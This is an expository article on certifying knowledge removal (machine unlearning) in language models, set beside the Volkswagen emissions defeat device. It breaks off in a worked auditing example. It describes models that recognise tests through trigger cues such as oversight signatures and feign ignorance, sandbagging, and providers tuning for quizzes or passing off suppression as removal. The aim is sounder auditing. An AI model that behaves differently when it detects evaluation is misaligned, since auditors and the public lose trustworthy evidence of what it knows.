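# Defeat devices in the certification of AI knowledge removal

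## Removing knowledge from a language model and certifying the result

Knowledge removal, which most of the technical literature calls machine unlearning, means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer holds specified information or abilities. Interest in it began with privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but it was unclear how companies could honour that right in models already trained on the data. Researchers have since applied the same methods to copyrighted text and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In all these cases, someone other than the developer needs to know whether the removal worked, and usually has little more than a test result to judge by.

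### Weights, forget set and reference model

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by repeatedly choosing a token according to these probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a list of billions of numbers in current systems. Developers set the weights by training the model on a huge body of text. They measure how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then adjust the weights slightly to raise that probability.

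Neural networks hold information in patterns spread over many weights at once, as Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) explain in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*. An engineer therefore can't find and delete a fact as they could a record in a database or search index. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), by the French data regulator CNIL, describes the contribution of each piece of data as "diffuse" and concludes that a company cannot, in general, identify the weights that correspond to a particular person. The developer also can't simply undo the training step that processed a particular page, because every later adjustment builds on it. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, a report that EU data regulators commissioned, adds that training involves a good deal of chance, so two runs on identical data can end in different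 weights.

Researchers define removal by comparison with a reference model, which is trained from scratch on only the material that the original model should keep. This material is called the retain set, and the material to be removed is called the forget set. Because the reference model was not trained on the forget set, it shows how a model behaves without that knowledge. A removal succeeds to the extent that the altered model resembles the reference model. Retraining a large model for every removal request costs far too much, so researchers have developed cheaper methods.

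A reference model will still answer some questions about the forget set correctly, because it can infer the answers from its training text. Gray and Smith (2025) give an example in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between researchers and data regulators. One sentence in the training text places Lucy at John's house on Saturday, and another places John's house in Washington. No sentence states that Lucy will be in Washington, but a model can infer it. The fair standard for an altered model is therefore to do no better than the reference, not to fail every question.

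### How a typical method works

Removal has two main aims. One is to take out personal or copyrighted data, in which case the forget set consists of particular records, such as one patient's file or one novel. The other is to take out hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In that case the target is an ability that the model may have learned by combining information from thousands of mostly harmless texts. The forget set is then only a sample of the subject, and nobody can list every document that would have to be left out of a reference model's training data.

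The common methods serve both aims. They continue the training, but reverse its direction for the forget set. Write *loss* for the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each correct token; ordinary training makes the loss small. A simple removal method makes the following quantity small instead:

λ × (loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set)

The minus sign rewards the model for giving low probability to the correct text of the forget set. The first term protects everything else, and λ sets how strongly. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey of such methods, call the plain version notoriously unstable. The instability arises because −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so training can always improve its score by lowering *p* further, and it begins to damage unrelated abilities. Later methods slow this process.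 Others leave the output probabilities alone and scramble the model's internal signals on forget-set topics. Some damage is still common. Participants in the meeting that Gray and Smith describe warned that removing knowledge of bioweapons can weaken a model in other sciences, and even in essay writing.

### Removal and suppression

None of this guarantees that the knowledge is gone. Suppose a model's training text included the home address of a woman named Anna Berg, and she asks for its removal. If the developer removes it, no request will produce the address more often than it would from a model that was never trained on it. If the developer only trains the model to reply "I don't know" when a user asks where Anna Berg lives, a user who asks for a filled-in delivery label for her may still get the right street. This is suppression, in which the knowledge stays in the model but does not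 appear in its answers, or at least not in the answers that anyone thought to check. A cruder form of suppression leaves the model unchanged and uses a filter to block any reply containing the street name.

Aslam and colleagues similarly distinguish between models that never contained the knowledge (or had it removed exactly), models that had it removed imperfectly, and models that still contain it but don't act on it. Whether the last case should count as unlearning is disputed. Gray and Smith report a strict definition that covers only retraining and changes to the weights, and a broad one that includes filters. They also report that in July 2025 most developers were using filters, and that none routinely used retraining or weight changes for unlearning.

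Suppression is not in itself fraudulent. If a company only wants its chatbot to stop reciting song lyrics, a good filter may be all it needs. But a filter is a poor substitute for removal if the complaint is that the model learned from the data at all, or if the company publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

### What a quiz score can show

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is a multiple-choice quiz. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has more than 3,000 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind, so that publishing them does little harm. To show that a removal worked, a developer gives the model the quiz before and after, and hopes its score falls to about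 25%, the score expected from guessing, while its scores on general-knowledge quizzes hold steady.

A model that has lost the knowledge will score about 25%, but so will one that retains all of it and picks option A whenever four options follow a question about viruses, provided the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters. Evaluators often take the model's answer to be whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, without letting it write anything. Training that disturbs those four probabilities is enough to ruin the score, and researchers have found real cases of forgetting about this shallow. General damage to the model also lowers the score, which is why there is a second set of quizzes.

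The 25% mark also stands in for a reference model that usually does not exist for hazardous knowledge. An experiment on personal-data-style removal shows how far such a stand-in can mislead. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) trained two small language models on known records, then built true reference models by repeating that training without the forget set. They applied a common test that measures how well the forgotten records can be told apart from records the model never had. A score of 0.5 means the test does no better than a coin flip, and auditors often read that as proof of forgetting. On one collection of texts, the reference models scored close to 0.5, as they should. On the other, one scored 0.257 and another 0.122, so models that had never trained on the records failed the test for having forgotten them. The comparison texts were at least partly responsible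 for the 0.257 score, which moved to 0.523 when Gulati and Wunder replaced them with better-matched ones.

They then tried three removal methods that need little compute, using a pairing of model and texts where the test did work. Some badly damaged models would have passed the test alone, but no method passed once the researchers also required that the change be specific to the forget set and that the model stay useful. The test measures a model's statistical familiarity with a text, not its answers to questions, so the figures do not carry over to WMDP. On WMDP too, though, a score at the level of guessing means little until someone has established what a model without the knowledge would score.

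### What a certificate would claim

The provider is the party that claims to have removed knowledge from a model, and the auditor is the party that checks the claim. A certification test is the fixed procedure whose result decides whether the auditor accepts the claim. Taken literally, a certificate based on such a test would show only that a particular version of the model scored no better on a particular day than a model without the knowledge. But the people who rely on the certificate take it to mean that the knowledge is gone. On that basis, a regulator would close a complaint, a data owner with no access to the weights might drop a legal claim, and a school or hospital might offer the model to the public. Their conclusion is an inference from a sample of the model's behaviour.

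In the research literature, "certified unlearning" refers to a mathematical guarantee, not an official certification. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. For any set of possible models, the probability that the removal procedure produces a model in that set must be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining without the forget set does so, plus a small allowance δ, and the same must hold with the two procedures exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, removal and retraining are statistically identical. If ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by about 10%, leaving δ aside. A data owner would want this guarantee, but the theory the paper builds on assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which large language models do not have. An auditor also cannot observe ε directly, so a certificate for these models would have to rest on tests.

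No regulator is known to certify knowledge removal today. The evidence for this is strongest for the European Union and France, where regulators have published detailed guidance. For the United States, Britain and Asia, the evidence is only that a search found no such scheme. Gulati and Wunder note that the GDPR's article on erasure does not define how to test a trained model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data regulators, came closest to the subject in July 2026 with its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), on which it took comments until 30 October. The EDPB concedes there that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model". For sensitive data that appears in a model's output, it asks first for filters and restrictions, and it treats unlearning that can guarantee deletion as something that technical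 progress may one day make possible.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law-firm commentary on the draft, objects that filters leave the data in the weights and only stop it from showing. A search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it is gone, but a model offers no equivalent. The commentary concludes that compliance will in substance mean a good record of diligence. CNIL recommends that developers test generative models with a carefully chosen list of queries to find out what the models have memorised about a person. The developers write, run and mark this test themselves.

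### Training for the test

If a certificate is introduced, there will be strong reasons to base it on a published, standardised test, because providers need to know what the auditor expects and results from different laboratories have to be comparable. But a provider who knows the test can also train for it. Lin and colleagues argue that providers have a motive to cheat, because removal makes a model less accurate and so less valuable, while outsiders cannot see whether it took place. Even a team with no intention to deceive selects for whatever lowers WMDP scores if it tries twenty versions of a method and keeps the one with the lowest score, and a method can lower the score without removing the knowledge.

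*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) aims to give users better evidence of deletion, but it also shows how far a score can diverge from the removal it is supposed to reflect. The provider compares the original model with the altered one and measures how much less probable the forget-set answers have become. If this gap clearly separates the forget set from the retain set, the removal counts as auditable. When a method does poorly on this measure, Tiwary et al. train the model further on the measure itself until the forget-set answers are about 400 times less probable per token than before, which sharply raises scores that had been too low.

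In the second stage, the finished service drafts its replies with the original model, which still holds all the knowledge, and uses the altered model only to detect and reject drafts that contain the forgotten material. Tiwary and colleagues describe this openly. By the definitions above, though, the service suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it, however good its audit score.

Lin and colleagues prove, within a game-theoretic model, that auditing is more cost-effective when the auditor discloses her inspection policy in advance than when she keeps it secret, because the commitment deters weak removal. This result concerns announcing how hard she will inspect, which is quite different from disclosing the test questions. The provider in the model can also improve his result only by unlearning more thoroughly, whereas real providers have other ways. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*,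 a survey of verification methods by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), warns that a provider may show only the favourable results, and that known weaknesses in the checks allow a dishonest provider to keep the data and still pass.

A provider who trains a model against a fixed test may end up with one that passes that test and fails any other. A worse possibility is that the model scores low only where the test can be recognised. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved in a similar way, running clean in the official emissions test and dirty on the road. The emissions test had a recognisable form, and so does a four-option quiz on virology.

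## Emissions defeat devices and the Volkswagen case

Before a carmaker can sell a new model, it must show regulators that the exhaust stays within legal limits. In most countries, a laboratory measures the exhaust while the car runs through a fixed sequence of speeds on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the driven wheels turn while the car stays in place. The FTP-75, the American test for city driving, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.77 km and includes both a cold and a hot start. Regulators publish the whole procedure so that an independent laboratory can repeat it and every manufacturer faces the same conditions.

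A manufacturer therefore knows in advance exactly what the car will go through in the test. A modern engine's computer, the engine control unit, constantly reads sensors for speed, temperature, air pressure and pedal position to calculate how much fuel to inject and when. During a test these readings follow one of a few known patterns and the steering wheel hardly moves, so software can detect the test from signals the car already collects.

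### What clean running costs

Diesel engines emit soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to asthma and other respiratory illnesses. Measures that reduce one pollutant often increase the other. Contag, Li and colleagues explain the trade-offs in *How They Did It* (2017). Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers NOx but produces more soot. A filter catches the soot, but it wears out sooner when there is more soot to catch. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles at normal load, while the standard required 120,000.

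The other controls also have drawbacks. A storage catalyst traps NOx but fills up within 30 to 300 seconds, and the engine must then burn a richer mixture for a few seconds to clear it, which uses extra fuel and makes more soot. Many larger diesels inject urea into the exhaust instead, but the urea tank needs repeated refilling.

Running the emissions controls at full strength costs almost nothing during a half-hour test, but over the life of a car it uses enough fuel, urea and filters for buyers to notice. Lin and colleagues describe a similar motive for AI providers who remove knowledge from their models.

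### How the Volkswagen software worked

Contag and colleagues divide a defeat device into two parts: a monitor that checks whether the car could be undergoing a test, and a component that changes the engine's behaviour when a test is ruled out. They reconstructed Volkswagen's version from the firmware (the software stored in the control unit) and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They could not be certain the documents were genuine, but they checked the key parts against the code.

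The documents call the monitor the "acoustic condition". It outputs a single variable, 1 for test mode and 0 for normal driving. In the version the researchers describe in most detail, the software could set the variable to 1 at engine start if the coolant, fuel and oil were each between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure was at least 795 hPa, which is normal at about 2,000 metres above sea level. Almost any start meets these conditions, on the road or in the laboratory, so an ordinary trip would usually begin in test mode.

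Several further checks could then end test mode. One used a timer that started when the driver first pressed the accelerator past a certain point, and another counted engine revolutions. Firmware from May 2007 onwards added a much more precise check, which compared the distance the car had covered with the distance it would have covered in an official test.

For each test profile, the firmware stored two curves, which gave the shortest and longest distance a car in that test should have covered after any given time. If a driver joined a motorway and covered 20 km in the first ten minutes, the car had already gone further than the whole FTP-75 test. It was therefore outside the band between that test's curves, and the software ruled the test out from then on. The trip could still match another test, so the software stayed in test mode until the car had left every stored band (later versions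 had seven), and then set the variable to 0.

The software protects the manufacturer by assuming, when in doubt, that the car is being tested. Mistaking a slow drive through town for a test only makes the car run clean for a while, whereas mistaking a test for ordinary driving may cause the car model to fail certification. The software can therefore be quite inaccurate as long as it never misses a test.

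Other parts of the software read the variable and chose between two sets of engine settings. They applied one correction to the amount of fuel injected in test mode and another on the road, where the correction depended on engine speed. The variable could also change the target for the air entering the engine, and therefore the amount of exhaust the engine recirculated. In documents from 2005, it affected only fuel injection and, in one version, the fuel rail. By 2009, it affected as many as ten subsystems.

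Bosch, not Volkswagen, probably wrote this code. Bosch made the control unit and its software, and carmakers adapted the software to each model by setting constants, such as the points on the curves. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created the defeat device and Volkswagen enabled it.

### What the firmware images contained

To find out how widely Volkswagen had used the device, the researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff. It searches firmware for the distance check, in which the software looks up two curves for the same moment and then compares both results with the distance travelled. They ran it on 926 firmware images, largely from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from the tuning scene, and detected a potential defeat device in 406.

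The 406 images contain only potential defeat devices, because a manufacturer can leave the check in the code but switch it off, as Volkswagen apparently did in six images for its Amarok pickup. There is stronger evidence for exhaust recirculation, which the variable could affect in at least 268 of the 406 images. In 247 of those, the researchers confirmed that the variable changed which settings the engine used. They analysed whatever firmware they could get, so 406 out of 926 is not an estimate of the share of cars with the device.

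Four images, apparently released in December 2014 for the Passat, also checked the steering wheel angle. They matched more official tests than any others in the collection. As the curves cover more tests, more ordinary trips fit one by chance, so another signal helps distinguish tests from ordinary driving. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions by December 2014.

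A monitor can also be crude. Contag and colleagues found one in the firmware of the Fiat 500X that relied mainly on a clock. For the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about as long as a standard test, the car could clear its NOx catalyst on a schedule labelled "homologation" (official approval). After that, only the "real driving" schedule applied, and the car cleared the catalyst less often. Fiat Chrysler had stated in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. CurveDiff would have missed this device because it searches only for distance curves.

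### From road measurements to a guilty plea

An official test could not have exposed this, because the software kept emissions low throughout the test. The evidence came from researchers at West Virginia University, who worked with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental research organisation, to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads in 2013. Their report, published in May 2014, raised questions about Volkswagen's emissions but could not prove that the cars contained a defeat device, because a faulty part or harder driving can also raise emissions.

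The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) investigated further. When they demanded an explanation in September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. On 18 September the EPA issued a formal notice of violation covering roughly 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015. In normal driving, these cars emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed. Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

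A second notice followed in November, for larger engines that emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen at first denied that the software in these engines was a defeat device, but within weeks it told the EPA that all its 3.0-litre diesels in the United States had contained one since 2009. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies, pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and pay another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. By then, the EPA had begun to screen for defeat devices as part of its routine oversight.

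### The legal definitions

*Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, an ICCT briefing by Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016), explains the two-step American definition. The broader term, "auxiliary emission control device", means "any element of design" that senses any parameter, such as temperature, the selected gear or the speed of the car or engine, in order to switch some part of the emission controls on or off, delay it or adjust how it works. Such an element is a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions reasonably expected in "normal vehicle operation and use".

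There are four exceptions. An element is not a defeat device if:

- the federal test procedure substantially includes the conditions in which it operates;
- the manufacturer can justify it as protecting the vehicle against damage or accident;
- it does no more than starting the engine requires; or
- it applies only to emergency vehicles and prevents a loss of power or speed during emergency work.

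Article 3(10) of EU Regulation 715/2007 combines the two steps into one definition, in nearly the same words. Article 5(2) bans defeat devices, with exceptions that closely follow the American ones but omit the one for emergency vehicles. The protection exception covers devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident "and for safe operation of the vehicle".

Neither definition mentions an intention to cheat. The only purpose they mention is adjusting the emission controls, which every such element does. Beyond that, what matters is what happens to those controls in normal use. General Motors learned this with its 1991 to 1995 Cadillacs, whose engines tended to stall. The company programmed them to burn a richer mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which cured the stalling but pushed carbon monoxide above the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning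 off. General Motors called the alleged violation a matter of interpretation, but it paid $11 million and had to recall the cars. The distinction between effect and intention also matters for knowledge removal, because training can produce a model that seems ignorant only under test conditions without anyone planning it.

American manufacturers must also disclose these elements before they can sell a car. An application for certification must list every auxiliary device, the parameters it senses and controls, and the justification for it. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must justify it in detail and explain why it is not a defeat device. The EPA can reject the explanation and refuse the certificate. The duty to disclose applies even when the manufacturer disputes that a device is a defeat device. While Volkswagen still denied that its 3.0-litre cars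 had a defeat device, it conceded that it had not followed the required notification process.

Muncrief and colleagues found no comparable procedure in the EU rules of the time, which did not set out how a manufacturer should declare a device or claim an exception, who should review the claim, or by what criteria. Volkswagen made use of these gaps when its representatives suggested to a British parliamentary committee that EU law did not forbid a car from recognising a test, and that exhaust recirculation was not part of the emission control system under the older standard. If that were right, changing the recirculation during a test would not involve a defeat device. Yet recirculation was the main control on NOx in most of the cars concerned.

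### Temperature and engine protection

Disputes over the exceptions are almost as old as emissions testing. In 1973 the EPA ordered Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota to stop using switches that turned off pollution controls in cold weather. The companies complied but insisted that the switches were not defeat devices. The same year Volkswagen paid $120,000 for failing to disclose two temperature-sensing switches. The EPA rejected the switches when Volkswagen disclosed them in its application for the next model year. In 1998 the agency announced fines totalling $83.4 million against seven manufacturers whose diesel engines shut off emission controls during motorway driving but not in the laboratory.

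These cases are difficult because some emissions controls must respond to temperature. Manufacturers say recirculated exhaust can damage a cold engine's components. A regulator cannot tell from the emissions alone whether reducing recirculation protects the engine or just saves money. After 2015, several European carmakers relied on the exception for engine protection. Renault said it limited exhaust recirculation when the outside air was below 17 °C or above 35 °C. BMW gave a similar explanation for a car that emitted 154 mg of NOx per kilometre in the official test but 428 mg when testers repeated the same cycle on the road with a warm engine.

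Muncrief and colleagues were unconvinced. They pointed out that a thermostat keeps a running engine at around 90 °C whatever the weather, so the temperature of the coolant or exhaust would be a better guide to the risk of damage. They also calculated that Paris is below 17 °C for 83% of the time, and London for 75%, so cars with Renault's settings would run under the exception most of the time. As for BMW's warm restart, the American test includes one, and diesels sold in the United States have to pass it.

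### The English judgment of 2026

In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on the meaning of Article 3(10) in a case that about 1.6 million claimants had brought against several carmakers. The trial covered 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën, according to Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026). Both sides accepted that the test's emission limits did not apply outside it. The claimants argued that any setting could still be a defeat device if it led to higher emissions outside the test.

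The judge, Sara Cockerill, chose a much narrower reading. According to the press summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense at least one parameter of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better when it senses a test. Reduced effectiveness on the road is not enough. This reading brings back an element of intention, but the purpose is described in the summary as objective, which suggests that a court would infer it from how the device operates and not from an engineer's private motives.

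In adopting this reading, Cockerill declined to follow *GSMB Invest*, a 2022 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice treated software that cut exhaust recirculation outside a range of outdoor temperatures as a defeat device. EU rulings made after Brexit do not bind English courts, and Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that she found both a factual error and flawed legal reasoning in this one. The same temperature control may now be a defeat device under EU law but lawful in England.

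Cockerill dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan, and upheld one each against Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën. She found that the Mercedes device, which manipulated the coolant temperature, was a prohibited defeat device even though it did not reduce the effectiveness of the emission controls. So in England a device can apparently be illegal without a proven effect on emissions, and a device that raises emissions considerably can be legal if it does not respond to the test.

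She also found that, on the claimants' reading, each of the five manufacturers would have had at least one defeat device among its sample cars, but most of the allegations would still have failed. Some devices operated only outside normal driving conditions, which she took to mean those that drivers commonly and regularly meet. For others, the claimants had not proved that the emission controls became less effective. Analysis on paper would usually not be enough to prove this, and she found none of the methods for isolating the effect of a single setting entirely satisfactory. She interpreted the exception for engine protection strictly, requiring an immediate risk of damage that creates a specific hazard while someone is driving. Protecting a filter from gradual wear would presumably not qualify.

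The ruling may still be overturned. On 8 October, the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026), but their lawyers say they will ask the Court of Appeal for permission directly (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026).

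## When an "unlearned" model counts as containing a defeat device

Emissions law defines defeat devices for engines. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026), a June preprint later published in the journal *Future Internet*, applies the idea to AI. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, argues that several problems researchers study separately share the structure of the Volkswagen software. These problems range from models that underperform on purpose to developers who tune a model for a leaderboard. His definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it covers both mechanisms installed by engineers and those produced by training.

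### Ferrara's three conditions

Take a model M and two collections of inputs: those in the test and those that the model receives in ordinary use. Let φ be the score that decides whether M passes. M contains a defeat device if some measurable property π of the input meets all of these conditions:

- Discriminator: P_test(π) ≠ P_use(π). The property is more common in one collection than in the other.
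- Swap: M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0). The model's outputs differ systematically depending on whether the input has the property, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
- Gap: E_test[φ(M)] − E_use[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0. The average score is better in the test than in use, by at least some amount Δ.

In a removal test, unlike most AI tests, the provider wants the model to give wrong answers, so φ has to be 1 for a wrong answer to a forget-set question and 0 for a right one. Ferrara treats sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability, the same way, because the low score gets the model approved.

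The discriminator condition excludes very little. Every WMDP question has four lettered options and few ordinary requests do, so the layout alone satisfies the condition. Many other features of any fixed test would too. In the journal version, Ferrara adds a small study of eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). All eight could tell test inputs from ordinary ones well above chance, but this did not always change their behaviour. Some adapted strongly to the opinions a user expressed, or changed their tone when the input showed signs of a test, but he found no overt demographic discrimination. A model's ability to recognise a test is therefore weak evidence that it behaves differently in one.

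Taken literally, the formulas also allow an unfair comparison between a virology quiz and ordinary traffic, which is mostly about other subjects. A model that had truly forgotten virology would still show a large gap between the two because it can answer questions about cooking. For knowledge removal, the ordinary inputs must therefore be requests for the same knowledge that the test covers.

The swap should be similarly restricted to cases where the model shows the knowledge in one setting but not in the other. Any model answers a quiz with a letter and a conversational question with a sentence, and that difference is harmless. The requirement that the change be undeclared resembles the American rule that carmakers list every auxiliary device. If a provider announces that its model will not answer four-option questions on virology, the auditor can ask in some other way. A provider who has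 not noticed the trigger cannot announce it, so the swap also counts as undeclared under Ferrara's wording.

### The stated and the intended criterion

The φ in the formula is what Ferrara calls the stated criterion, the score on which the test formally depends. He distinguishes it from the intended criterion, an accurate measurement of the property the test is supposed to measure. A defeat device satisfies the stated criterion while defeating the intended one. Volkswagen's cars, for example, met the laboratory limit for NOx, but the laboratory figure no longer reflected what they emitted on the road.

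For knowledge removal, the stated criterion might be "at most 27% on the quiz". The intended criterion is harder to define because people want different things from removal. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", would reserve the term for methods that aim to match a reference model. On this view, suppression, which stops a model from producing certain content, is a matter of policy, and the provider chooses what the policy covers. *SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts existing methods by the same distinction and notes that suppression can be applied anywhere between the user's prompt and the model's output. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that treating removal and suppression as interchangeable leads to confusion about what a method can do for legal compliance.

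A certificate has to specify its criterion before anyone can say whether a model defeats it. A model that keeps the material in its weights but never reveals it to users meets the criterion if the certificate requires only that users not obtain the material, but fails if the certificate requires removal, whether or not the model contains a defeat device.

### Triggers, swaps and origins

Ferrara classifies defeat devices by their trigger, by the kind of swap and by origin. He lists five kinds of trigger, and each could occur in a removal test:

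- Prompt pattern: a feature of the wording or layout, such as lettered options.
- Metadata: a signal outside the text, such as the account from which the auditor sends her questions.
- Actor identity: clues in the conversation about who is asking.
- Distribution fingerprint: a detectable difference between the test inputs and ordinary ones that no single pattern captures. The usual example is a model that met the test questions in training, which is a real possibility with a public quiz like WMDP.
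- Oversight signature: any hint that someone is monitoring or assessing the model.

Ferrara's clearest example of a metadata trigger is the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted in April 2025 to LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences. It briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public. Ferrara also expects a sixth kind of trigger, in which a model detects attempts to find its discriminator, although he has no documented case.

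Swaps can raise performance in the test, lower it, or change only the model's style. Swaps that lower performance help a model pass a removal test. Ferrara divides these into concealing an ability and refusing to answer. He calls a device engineered if an operator deliberately built it in and emergent if it arose in training. Emergence is weak if the developer's training conditions shaped the device, for instance through questions in the format of a test, and strong if nothing in those conditions was aimed at it. Removal training that relies on quiz questions could therefore produce a weakly emergent device, while a model that worked out for itself when to feign ignorance would have a strongly emergent one.

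Ferrara classifies thirty cases, nineteen as emergent and eleven as engineered. None of the strongly emergent cases involves a refusal to answer or a metadata trigger, and he suggests that both may usually need deliberate engineering. But he gathered the cases from the literature and sorted them himself, so the counts depend on what researchers have looked for as much as on how models behave.

### Robust cleanness

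An older definition from software engineering does not require a discriminator. In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) call a program "doped" if it is not "clean". In their simplest version, a program is clean if it gives the same outputs for the same standard inputs under all relevant settings. For example, a printer should print an ordinary document the same way with any compatible cartridge. Volkswagen's software trivially passes this version, because the standard inputs are those of the official test and the software misbehaved only outside them. A removal certificate that depends on one quiz would likewise miss knowledge that the model reveals only outside that quiz.

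Robust cleanness extends the requirement to the neighbourhood of the test. For a program S that always gives the same output for the same input, it reads:

if i is a standard input and d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in, then d_out(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ κ_out

The distance d_in measures how far another input i′ is from the standard input i, and the threshold κ_in sets the maximum distance that counts as close. The distance d_out and the threshold κ_out do the same for the outputs. Inputs close to the test inputs must give outputs close to the test outputs.

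D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate this with a toy engine whose throttle position x can go up to 2, although the official test only goes up to 1. Emissions equal x³ divided by twice the dose of a cleaning fluid. An honest program always injects x² units of the fluid, so it emits x/2. The doped program does the same within the test range but injects only x units beyond it, where emissions rise to x²/2. Both programs emit 0.5 at x = 1, but at x = 2 the honest one emits 1 and the doped one emits 2. With κ_in = 2 and κ_out = 1, the honest program is robustly clean because its emissions never vary by more than 1. The doped program is not, because its emissions at x = 1 and x = 2 differ by 1.5.

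A stricter variant replaces the fixed threshold with a function f, so that a small departure from the test permits only a small change in behaviour: d_out(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′)). If f allows outputs to differ by half as much as the inputs, moving the throttle from 1 to 1.5 may change emissions by at most 0.25, but the doped program changes them by 0.625.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe the standard inputs, the two distances and the two thresholds as a contract between manufacturer and user. They picture a tube around each standard input and another around its output. While the input stays inside its tube, the output must stay inside the other. The contract requires nothing once the input leaves its tube, so that the definition doesn't penalise legitimate behaviour. For example, there may be good reason for a smart battery to refuse an unusually strong current from another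 company's charger. But the same limit lets a manufacturer who negotiates a narrow tube cheat just outside it.

Whether a model counts as containing a defeat device depends on its behaviour, not on what the manufacturer intended. D'Argenio and colleagues include intention in their informal description of doping but leave it out of their formal definitions because it is hard to establish. Their example is an iPhone 6 software update that disabled phones repaired by unauthorised shops. This looked like a deliberate punishment but turned out to be a glitch, which Apple later fixed. An investigator who had only the phones could not have told the difference. Intention is even harder to establish for AI models, because training may produce behaviour that no one chose. A definition based on behaviour lets an auditor reject a certificate without first deciding whether anyone is to blame.

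### Closeness between questions

Throttle positions are numbers, so the distance between them is obvious, but questions in words have no such natural measure. *NLP Verification* (2024), a paper on proving that language software behaves reliably, compares two ways to define which sentences are close to a given one. Both rely on the list of numbers that software uses to represent a sentence. The first draws a region around that list without regard to meaning. The second rewords the sentence in ways that should preserve its meaning and draws the region around all the versions.

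For knowledge removal, closeness has to depend on meaning, because replacing one virus's name with another changes only a single word but may change the right answer, while rewording the question as a worried patient would ask it may change almost every word without changing the answer. A workable rule is that two questions are close if they call for the same fact and differ only in features from an agreed list, such as lettered options, exam instructions or a formal tone. The distance could be the number of features that differ. D'Argenio and colleagues require only that a distance be symmetric and zero between an input and itself, so this count would qualify.

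*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends a comparison of this kind, using pairs of prompts that have the same content and differ only in how much they resemble an evaluation. Keeping the content the same takes care. For example, adding four answer options to an open question changes its content, because the model can then infer that the answer is one of the four.

For programs that involve chance, D'Argenio and colleagues compare two inputs by requiring every possible output for one to have a close match among the possible outputs for the other. That is too weak for a language model that picks its words at random. Such a model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the range of possible outputs hardly changes from one question to the next. For a removal test, the natural output to compare is the share of right answers over many questions.

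### A worked example

Suppose a provider removes a model's knowledge of virology and submits the model for certification. The auditor tests it on the same facts twice, first with the multiple-choice certification quiz and then with questions phrased as a user might ask them. These questions mention the quiz's four options in running text, so guessing would score about 25% on either test. A reference model is usually unavailable, but this auditor has one and tests it in the same way. All the figures here are invented.

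The altered model scores 26% on the quiz and 58% in ordinary phrasing. The reference model scores 27% and 28%. The excess gap is the altered model's difference minus the reference model's:

(58 − 26) − (28 − 27) = 32 − 1 = 31 points

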